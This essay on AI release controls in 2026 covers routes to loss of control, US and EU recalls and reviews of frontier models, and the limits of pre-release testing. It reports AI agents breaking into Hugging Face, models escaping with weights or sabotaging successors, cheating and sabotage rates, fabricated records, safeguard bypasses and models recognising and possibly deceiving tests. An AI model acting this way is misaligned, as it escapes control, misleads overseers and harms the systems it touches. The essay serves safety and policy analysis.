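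Release controls can also give developers a commercial reason to fix faults. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model loses revenue every week it can't sell it. If the model fails a required safety check because it is misaligned, fixing the misalignment becomes the quickest way to start selling it. This works only as far as the check measures the fault itself, because otherwise the company has a reason to make the model pass without fixing it.

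Release controls are probably most valuable when they prevent an irreversible open-weight release. If a government wrongly approves a hosted model, it can order the developer to withdraw it from customers the following week, but it cannot recall an open-weight model. The safeguards in the weights may not help much. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop attacks when working as an agent.

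However, defenders lose something if nobody publishes weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Hugging Face had first asked leading closed models for help, but that their safeguards made them refuse. This is a good argument for giving defenders trusted access to closed models, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of a model that might be able to sustain itself without human help.

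### What this does for each route

Release controls do least against a rogue deployment inside the developer. The agents run on the developer's chips with permissions from its staff, so withholding the model from customers removes none of their opportunities to go rogue. The commercial incentive to fix a model before selling it may help indirectly, since a company that corrects the model's aims for customers also gets a safer model for its own use. But the correction may come after the model has been working inside the company for months, and a company that never intends to sell the model lacks this incentive.

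How far release controls can prevent a model from escaping with a copy of its weights depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Limiting the release of a hosted model reduces the number of customers' agents that might find a way to the weights, but it doesn't affect the agents inside the company. Giving defenders time to prepare is more useful here, because an escaped agent has to find somewhere to run and hide. Publishing an open-weight model has most of the same effects as an escape, so a control that stops publication blocks this route almost completely for that model, unless somebody steals the weights.

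If an older model has sabotaged its successor, checking the successor is one of the last chances to find out before customers rely on it. A staged release adds another, since behavior the tests missed may show up among the first customers while the developer can still withdraw the model. These controls protect customers but don't repair the developer's training process, and the older model may already be working on the next successor.

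Gradual handover to AI systems takes years, and a release control delays it by weeks or months. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, hoping that people would adapt between them. That hope is reasonable for a specific danger such as fake news, but less convincing for a benefits agency whose staff slowly lose the ability to do casework. The agency wouldn't start training caseworkers just because a product arrived three months later. Conditions on a release could do more than delay the handover. For example, a license might require any public body that uses a model for casework to keep staff who can check the model's decisions. But a government could impose that rule directly on the agency, and it would then apply whichever model the agency used.

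The case for release controls is therefore strong for open-weight models, moderate for sabotage and for escapes from hosted systems, and weak for the other two routes.

### Open-weight models from elsewhere

A government can stop an open-weight release only if it has authority over the developer, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. On July 23, 2026, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to release the model's weights at the end of the month. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't interfere, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models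 by a wide margin*. The institutes could warn people about the model, but neither government could make its release conditional on the result, and Moonshot went on to publish the weights.

Most estimates put the best open-weight models between two and seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in overall capability in the first part of 2026, and in October it put the gap in cyber capability at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which advocates open models, calculated a gap of 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. The engineer Sebastian Raschka has tracked releases up to December 2026 and generally finds a gap of two to six months. By his measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after that model's release, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

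These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily use in training. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the jump in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

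The gap between a closed model being ready and an equally capable open-weight model appearing abroad limits how long it is useful for one country to hold the closed model back. Suppose the gap is five months. A three-month hold gives defenders three extra months before the closed model's public release. A twelve-month hold gives them only five months before the capability is widely available. For the remaining seven months, anyone with enough chips can run the open-weight model without safeguards, while customers still can't get the closed model that has them.

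Holding a model back might also slow down rival developers, who can't easily train on the outputs of a model they can't query. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly by *distillation*, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, in this case Claude. He also thinks distillation explains only part of Kimi K3's ability, so holding a model back would probably delay rivals somewhat but not stop them from catching up.

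Not everyone can use published weights. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes a model's availability from people's practical access to it, which depends partly on their resources. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more specialized chips for running it. For now, these hardware requirements limit how many people could leave such a model running unattended and how easily a copy could move to other machines. But many companies and governments can afford the hardware, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the leading models within a year or less.

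OpenAI faced a smaller version of this problem in 2019. Students reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its staged release, and one group published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the results. Reproducing a leading model is now far too expensive for students, but several well-funded companies are doing it.

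#### China's draft controls

Chinese export controls could cover many of the models that American and British controls miss. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Developers would need a license to export a model's weights if the model has at least two trillion parameters (individual weights), took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, are above the size threshold, and none is above the training threshold.

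Some provisions of China's draft AI export curbs bear directly on loss of control. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would completely ban exports of AI with powerful cyber capabilities, including escaping from sandboxes and self-replication. The Straits Times reports in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* that China's commerce ministry listed keeping AI "under human control" among the aims.

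The controls have large exemptions, though. They wouldn't apply to technology that is already public, and open-source exports would get simplified treatment such as automatic licenses. ChinaTalk notes that companies therefore have a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final. Colville asks whether the rule will mostly add paperwork or become a new way to control open-source AI. As drafted, it looks closer to paperwork for most open-weight releases, but the government could later stop granting licenses automatically. Export controls also don't restrict agents that a Chinese company runs within China.

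#### Restricting use instead

A country that can't prevent a foreign release can still restrict what its own companies use. In July 2026, the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models, @IT reports. Google and OpenAI were among 235 companies that signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Chinese models already accounted for 63% of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, up from 4.5% at the start of 2025. OpenRouter is only one part of the market, but the increase suggests that a ban would be disruptive. It would prevent American companies from giving these models powerful permissions, but it wouldn't affect copies elsewhere.

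Strict controls on closed models may also push users toward models that the controls don't cover. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access. But it warns that restrictions on American models encourage other countries to rely on open weights or build their own models. A release control could then cover a shrinking share of the world's AI even if every American company obeyed it. The voluntary review that the White House introduced in 2026 reportedly doesn't cover open-source models.

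### Stolen and leaked weights

Requiring a license to release a model does not stop someone from stealing or leaking its weights. According to Solaiman, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. The leak did limited harm because the company was going to publish the weights anyway. If a government had blocked the release because the model was dangerous, a leak would have defeated the purpose of the decision.

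Withholding a model from release keeps it from customers but does not secure the server that stores it. This is one reason *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that a development license could require protection against theft before a training run begins. A release control could include a similar requirement, but by the time of a pre-release review, the weights have existed for weeks or months and may already have been stolen.

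### Changes after approval

Approval covers the tested system, which may differ from the one customers are using a month later. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes how providers can change a released model's behavior without telling the public, updating the version number or repeating the safety tests. They can do this without touching the weights, by changing the model's standing instructions or the rule for which model answers which request. *GardenBench* (2026), a small set of tests for daily use, recorded a slight drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance between July 26 and July 27, 2026. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The drop may have been a coincidence, but outsiders without a daily test would have had no reason to suspect a change before the announcement.

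New tools and permissions matter more for loss of control than a small change in test scores. A model that can read a company's invoices becomes much more dangerous when somebody lets it pay them, and more so if it can also start other agents to help. OpenAI's always-on "dots", for example, gave Astra a new way to act after its release. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that changes to an agent's memory, tools and working procedures can alter its behavior even if its weights stay the same, and recommends testing the complete configuration.

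A model could also pass a review and then become considerably more capable without anyone training a new one. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power to produce an answer.

Reviewers should repeat the check whenever something important changes, but they may not have to repeat all of it, which would be impractical for companies that update their products constantly. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that after an update, reviewers need to re-examine only the conclusions whose conditions have changed. If an agent gets access to payments, they need new evidence about what it does with money, but they could probably keep their earlier results on whether it helps people make weapons. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that outside reviewers should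 be able to assess a proposed change quickly, before it takes effect.

This could work for changes the developer makes to a hosted model. But customers connect their own tools and write their own instructions, often without the developer knowing the details. A regulator can require the developer to limit what customers connect, but it can't review every customer's setup. People who use an open-weight model don't have to report anything to the developer or the regulator.

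### A calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much these gaps matter. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that the total risk of a catastrophic loss of control is 10%, and that 40% of this risk passes through releases that the control covers. The check catches half of the dangerous models, and catching one removes 80% of the risk from its release. The control then saves

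10% × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 percentage points,

which reduces the total risk from 10% to 8.4%. Even a perfect check that removed all of the risk from every dangerous release would save only 4 points, because the other 6 never pass through a covered release.

Release controls may also add risk. While a developer waits for permission to release a model, it can keep using the model internally, perhaps with weaker safeguards than customers would get. If this adds one percentage point of risk, the net effect of the controls depends heavily on the share of the risk that comes through the releases they cover.

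| Share of the risk passing through covered releases | Saving (percentage points) | Saving after subtracting 1 point for longer internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.2 |

With these numbers, the control leaves the total risk unchanged if the share is 25% and increases it if the share is lower. Nobody has measured the real share. People who worry mostly about rogue deployments and sabotage inside AI companies, or who expect the danger to come from foreign open-weight models, should estimate a low share. The estimate should be higher for people who expect trouble to begin when millions of customers give agents access to their systems, or when a company within the government's authority publishes powerful weights.

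The calculation also assumes that the models the check catches are as dangerous, on average, as the ones it misses. This is optimistic, because a model that can recognize a test and deceive the testers is probably more dangerous than one that can't. If the half that the check catches carries only a quarter of the risk, the reduction in risk at a 40% share falls to 0.8 points, and the extra internal use turns it into an increase of 0.2 points.

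The one-point penalty comes from delay, so it can be avoided. Requiring safeguards needn't add a penalty if the developer can meet the requirement without postponing the release. A waiting period needn't add one either if the developer must restrict its own use of the model for as long as its customers wait.

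## Release controls in practice in 2026

Between April and September 2026, companies and the US government held back or withdrew several leading models, mainly because they feared cyberattacks. They rarely cited loss of control. These cases are therefore good evidence of how quickly release controls can work and who decides to use them, but much weaker evidence of whether the controls can keep an AI system under human control.

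### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

The first case was Anthropic's own decision, announced on April 7, not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would instead use the model to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

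Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, though no law required it to withhold the model. The company and its outside testers had examined the model for loss of control, but the public announcement was about hacking. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with much stronger safeguards against cyber misuse.

When a developer restricts a valuable model to selected users, other people will want a say in the selection. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give another 70 organizations access to Mythos. It cited national security, but it also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government, a concern that had little to do with safety.

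### Voluntary testing and the June order

On May 5, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave the center versions with few or no safeguards. The agreements are voluntary, and NIST's announcement doesn't mention a waiting period or a power to stop a launch.

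The tests focus on what models can do on request in cyber, biological and chemical risk areas, so they are only indirectly relevant to loss of control. Hacking skills would help an agent escape, but the tests provide little evidence of how a model will act unprompted.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for government access to new models for up to 30 days before a developer releases them to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release, but government access could start earlier than that if the partners use a model before its public launch. Because 30 days is a maximum, the order doesn't create a fixed waiting period. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports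 that a draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can decline to take part, and the order includes an explicit statement that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It doesn't mention loss of control, and its section on crime covers people who use AI to break into computers, but not agents that break in without anyone's instruction.

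### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government imposed a much stronger control on two versions of one Anthropic model, both released on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either version. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report published in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

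The reason, which emerged later, was that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have been right about the flaw and still handled Amazon's warning badly.

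The US government and Britain's AISI were among those who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within three days of the launch, officials were treating a single further finding as grounds for a recall, although nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass had to be to justify one.

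#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on export-control law, which allows the Commerce Department to inform a company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the law authorizes his letter. The regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, such as Russia and China, but his letter covered all foreign nationals.

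It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Customers send prompts and receive answers, but never see the weights. The department has traditionally treated the release of a technology as the transfer of something like source code, and cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that distillation lets foreign companies copy much of a model's ability. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because people can also reverse-engineer an ordinary program's source code, yet the rules don't treat selling the program as releasing that code.

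At least one company sued on June 23. In July, the head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied. In practice, it could refuse only by going to court or risking the penalties.

#### How the restrictions ended

On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of organizations to use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on both versions on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

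In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Google and Microsoft for rating the severity of such bypasses. The proposed criteria are how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible for assessing misuse, but they don't cover a model that acts badly without a malicious user.

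The recall showed that a government can cut off customers' access to a hosted model within hours. It would have been a poor response to a model that was out of control, because the restrictions depended on the user's nationality. The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so for two weeks a release control also restricted use inside a developer. But under Lutnick's letter, American employees could still use the same model, with whatever permissions it had.

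### The staggered launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but the government asked for a limited preview. The request came from the offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. Lutnick had also called Sam Altman to advise against even a gradual launch until other agencies had agreed. On June 26, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

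The voluntary framework from the June order didn't exist yet, and OpenAI cited no legal requirement, so in principle it could have refused. But Anthropic's models were still under export controls, and few companies would have wanted to be next. OpenAI complied, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it argued that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, Altman wrote that he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

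The reported worry was that GPT-5.6 had hacking abilities like those of Mythos. OpenAI's own tests had placed the model below the company's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. The model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but hadn't turned them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to look for general ways around the model's safeguards, which include filters for cyber and biological misuse.

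On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress says government approval of releases became formal practice at this point. The White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, but the distinction probably made little difference to a company waiting to launch.

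The Hugging Face breach was already under way while officials were vetting OpenAI's customers. Shortening or lengthening the customer list would not have affected the agents involved.

### The confidential framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the beginning of August and presented it to companies at the White House on August 4. Those present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it (Nolan, 2026). The administration did not publish the framework. The threshold for covered models is classified under the June order, but the framework itself need not be. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official defended the decision by saying the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

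Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release, although the case for controlling releases is strongest for these models.

During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had used it, and employees would have limited access. If this applies to the developer's own staff, it would help prevent the extra risk of using a model internally while customers wait. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release, so the restriction on internal use would come late in a model's development.

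Even the companies involved may not know the exact rules. They couldn't photograph or scan the final document and had to rely largely on memory, according to a September Axios *Scoop* (2026). One person said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. The final version included no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although the Hugging Face breach was already known. Companies also don't have to publish the results of a review or say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

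Keeping the cyber tests secret has some justification, since a published list would help developers train models to pass them and might help attackers too. But it's hard to see how this justifies hiding who decides, how long they have, or what happens when a model fails.

### The review of Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities, and the company submitted it for review under the new framework. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had requested no changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Sam Altman called the process productive.

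Outsiders cannot tell how much the government review delayed Astra's launch, because safety work and a shortage of chips may also have contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI postponed the model for an unspecified time to add safeguards after the Hugging Face breach. The limited release that began on September 3 also gave the company time to expand its computing capacity for a very large model.

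Astra's release involved tests relevant to loss of control, but they weren't part of the American review, as far as anyone has disclosed. OpenAI's system card includes evaluations of Astra's alignment by AISI and by Apollo Research, a private group that tests models for deception. AISI also examined how well people can monitor the model. Neither organization could block the launch. The American review's criteria and results are secret, so the reviewers may have known about Astra's unauthorized attacks in AISI's simulations and judged the safeguards sufficient, or they may have looked only at hacking on request.

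| Control | Legal basis | Length | Could the developer refuse? | What the tests or review covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview withheld, April | None (company decision) | No general release; a similar model followed after nine weeks | Not applicable | Cyber capability decisive; the company also tested for loss of control |
| CAISI agreements, May | Voluntary agreements | No waiting period announced | Yes | Cyber, biological and chemical risks |
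| Executive order, June 2 | Presidential order, voluntary for developers | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Yes | Cyber capabilities |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive, June 12 | Export-control law, disputed | 18 days, after release | Only by going to court or risking penalties | A way around cyber safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 | Government request | 12 days until the reported go-ahead | On paper | Reportedly cyber capabilities |
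| Astra review, by September | Voluntary framework | Undisclosed | On paper | Undisclosed; AISI and Apollo separately tested alignment |

### What the European Union can do

The European Union's rules are set out in a public law, while the United States uses a confidential framework. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to RUSI, Articles 91 and 92 allow it to demand information and documents, evaluate a model, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to regulators.

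The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers loss of control. This gives European officials a clearer reason than American officials to ask about it, but they may still struggle to get good answers. The Code calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term, and RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

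The main weakness is timing. Developers must assess and reduce risks before they put a model on the European market, but the Commission can evaluate the model itself only afterwards, according to The Next Web. This may be enough for a hosted model. If the Commission found a serious problem in Astra a month after its launch, it could have the model withdrawn from European customers, much as Lutnick did with Fable 5.

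Neither the American framework nor European law offers a dependable way to stop an open-weight release. The American framework excludes open models. European law covers many of them, but the European Commission may not be able to examine them in time. A model that its developer never sells could escape both reviews, unless courts broadly interpret when the European law applies to internal use.

### How likely governments are to block a release

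In the same LEAP survey that produced the catastrophe forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at 50% by 2030, and the median expert put it at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Lutnick sent his letter two days after the survey closed. It didn't count, because the question was about preventing a release and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already available. The distinction matters for open-weight models, because a release can't be reversed once people have downloaded the weights.

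GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. The government limited its initial release for national security reasons, but did so through a request that OpenAI accepted. The forecasters who expected restrictions to come late had argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action. The GPT-5.6 launch formally fits that description, but OpenAI's restraint was arguably not fully voluntary, since the government had just switched off a competitor's model.

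Forecasters who expected early restrictions named Article 93 as the earliest plausible trigger. If the Commission can evaluate models only once they are on the market, its first use of that power seems more likely to be a withdrawal, which wouldn't count either. A 50% chance by 2030 could therefore be about right for a formal ban but much too low for government influence over releases, which began within weeks of the survey.

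### Useful improvisation, or licensing without law?

The favorable view of the year is that the leading companies were submitting models for review within five months of the Mythos announcement, even though the government had little to work with. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law, and Trump had scrapped an earlier requirement for companies to share safety test results. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to do the work the administration had assigned it. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, told Axios that the administration's efforts were right for both the companies and the government in the circumstances, but that the country should never have been in this position.

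The delays were also short. Public access to Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks, with a better filter, and GPT-5.6 received approval in less than two weeks. Defenders used Mythos Preview to help repair real flaws. If these models had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting for Congress would have been much worse than acting without it.

The Center for American Progress considers the result a de facto licensing system. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a government sometimes needs to restrict a model quickly. But it objects that the president can now decide which models come out, when, and who gets them first, without authority from Congress, public criteria or a clear way to challenge the decisions in court. An administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company's product while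 its competitor's went on sale.

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, so many people suspected that the June directive was a punishment. No public evidence settles whether it was. If the government had published its criteria, it could have shown that it was treating Anthropic like any other company.

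Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions just before release don't slow the development of more powerful models, and that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone needs. The EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) raises the commercial concern that large companies have seen the rules while open-source developers were largely left out.

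Improvisation was reasonable in June, when nobody had a procedure, so the defenders have the better argument about the emergency. It was harder to defend in September, when the administration had a procedure and kept it secret, which is why the critics have the better argument about the institutions. Secrecy also makes the control less effective as a safety measure. A review gives a developer a commercial reason to fix a fault only if the developer knows the fault will delay the launch, and outside researchers can't point out gaps in tests they have never seen.

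Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. A law like that could work almost as fast as the June directive, since an official could act first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. The review would cover loss of control only if Congress included it in the criteria, and it is much easier to measure a model's hacking ability than to measure whether it will stay under control.

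## Whether tests before release can detect the danger

Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A regulator who blocks a release can point to something the model did, but one who permits it has to rely on the absence of dangerous behavior in a limited number of attempts, during which the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

### What a test has to establish

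Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, such as breaking into a network. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do. Testers might give an agent an ordinary job with an opportunity to cheat or sabotage the work, and count how often it does so. Safeguard tests measure how reliably monitoring and access limits stop a model when it misbehaves.

Loss of control through an agent's unauthorized actions requires failure on all three counts, so convincing evidence of safety on any one would be enough.

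Capability is the easiest thing for tests to establish, because a single success shows that the model has it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 runs, but the first success was enough to show that it could.

Evidence about safeguards goes out of date as models improve. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 and based partly on 25 expert interviews, concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked but depended on conditions likely to weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

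Propensity is the hardest to test, because not seeing a behavior in a few scenarios doesn't show that it never happens. When AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage, Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The later Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share the problem, but AISI cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

### The arithmetic of rare behavior

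Suppose an agent takes a seriously unauthorized action once in 10,000 runs, and testers run it 1,000 times. If the runs are independent, the chance that the testers never see the behavior is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90,

or about 90%. Once customers have run the agent a million times, the expected number of such actions is 100.

| True rate | Chance that 1,000 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected cases in a million uses |
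|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 0.01% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3,000,000 | 1 |

If *n* independent test runs produce no incidents, testers can be 95% confident only that the true incident rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand runs without an incident are therefore compatible with almost 3,000 incidents in a million uses.

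Large samples are expensive when tasks are long. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on AISI's range had a median cost of $168, so 30,000 runs at that price would cost about $5 million. Twelve runs were plenty to establish a capability, but 12 runs of a propensity test with no misbehavior would rule out only misbehavior rates above about 22%.

Even a low measured rate of cheating may be too high for an agent that works all day. The security startup Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model it tested, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At that rate, an agent with ten opportunities to cheat each day would cheat about once every 12 days.

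The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but testers usually repeat a modest set of scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, but only two scenarios produced a substantial amount of cheating. Without those two, the model would have looked almost perfectly honest, however many times the testers repeated the others.

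Testers can improve their chances by looking for situations that provoke misbehavior. If a provocation raises the rate of misbehavior from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, 1,000 runs will almost certainly reveal the problem. OpenAI gives automated auditing agents a lot of computing power for this search. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). But the results depend on the agents' access and resources, and they don't show how often the same problems occur in real use, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes. An audit can give a developer good reason to delay a release and fix a problem without revealing how much risk will remain.

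### Models that recognize tests

Running a test more times helps less if the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

A model can start doing this without being trained to. OpenAI studied a stage of training meant to improve the capabilities of o3, one of its older models. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tests. This may have happened because reasoning about how a task will be graded helps a model get high scores.

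UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of its behavior, and a judge then scored each one from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a connection. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports equivalent figures of 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The two results for Mythos 5.2 are compatible, because a model can often consider that it might be in a test without acting on it.

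In the same LessWrong post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Readers can't correct the audit's results for this awareness without knowing whether it makes the model behave better or worse, and by how much.

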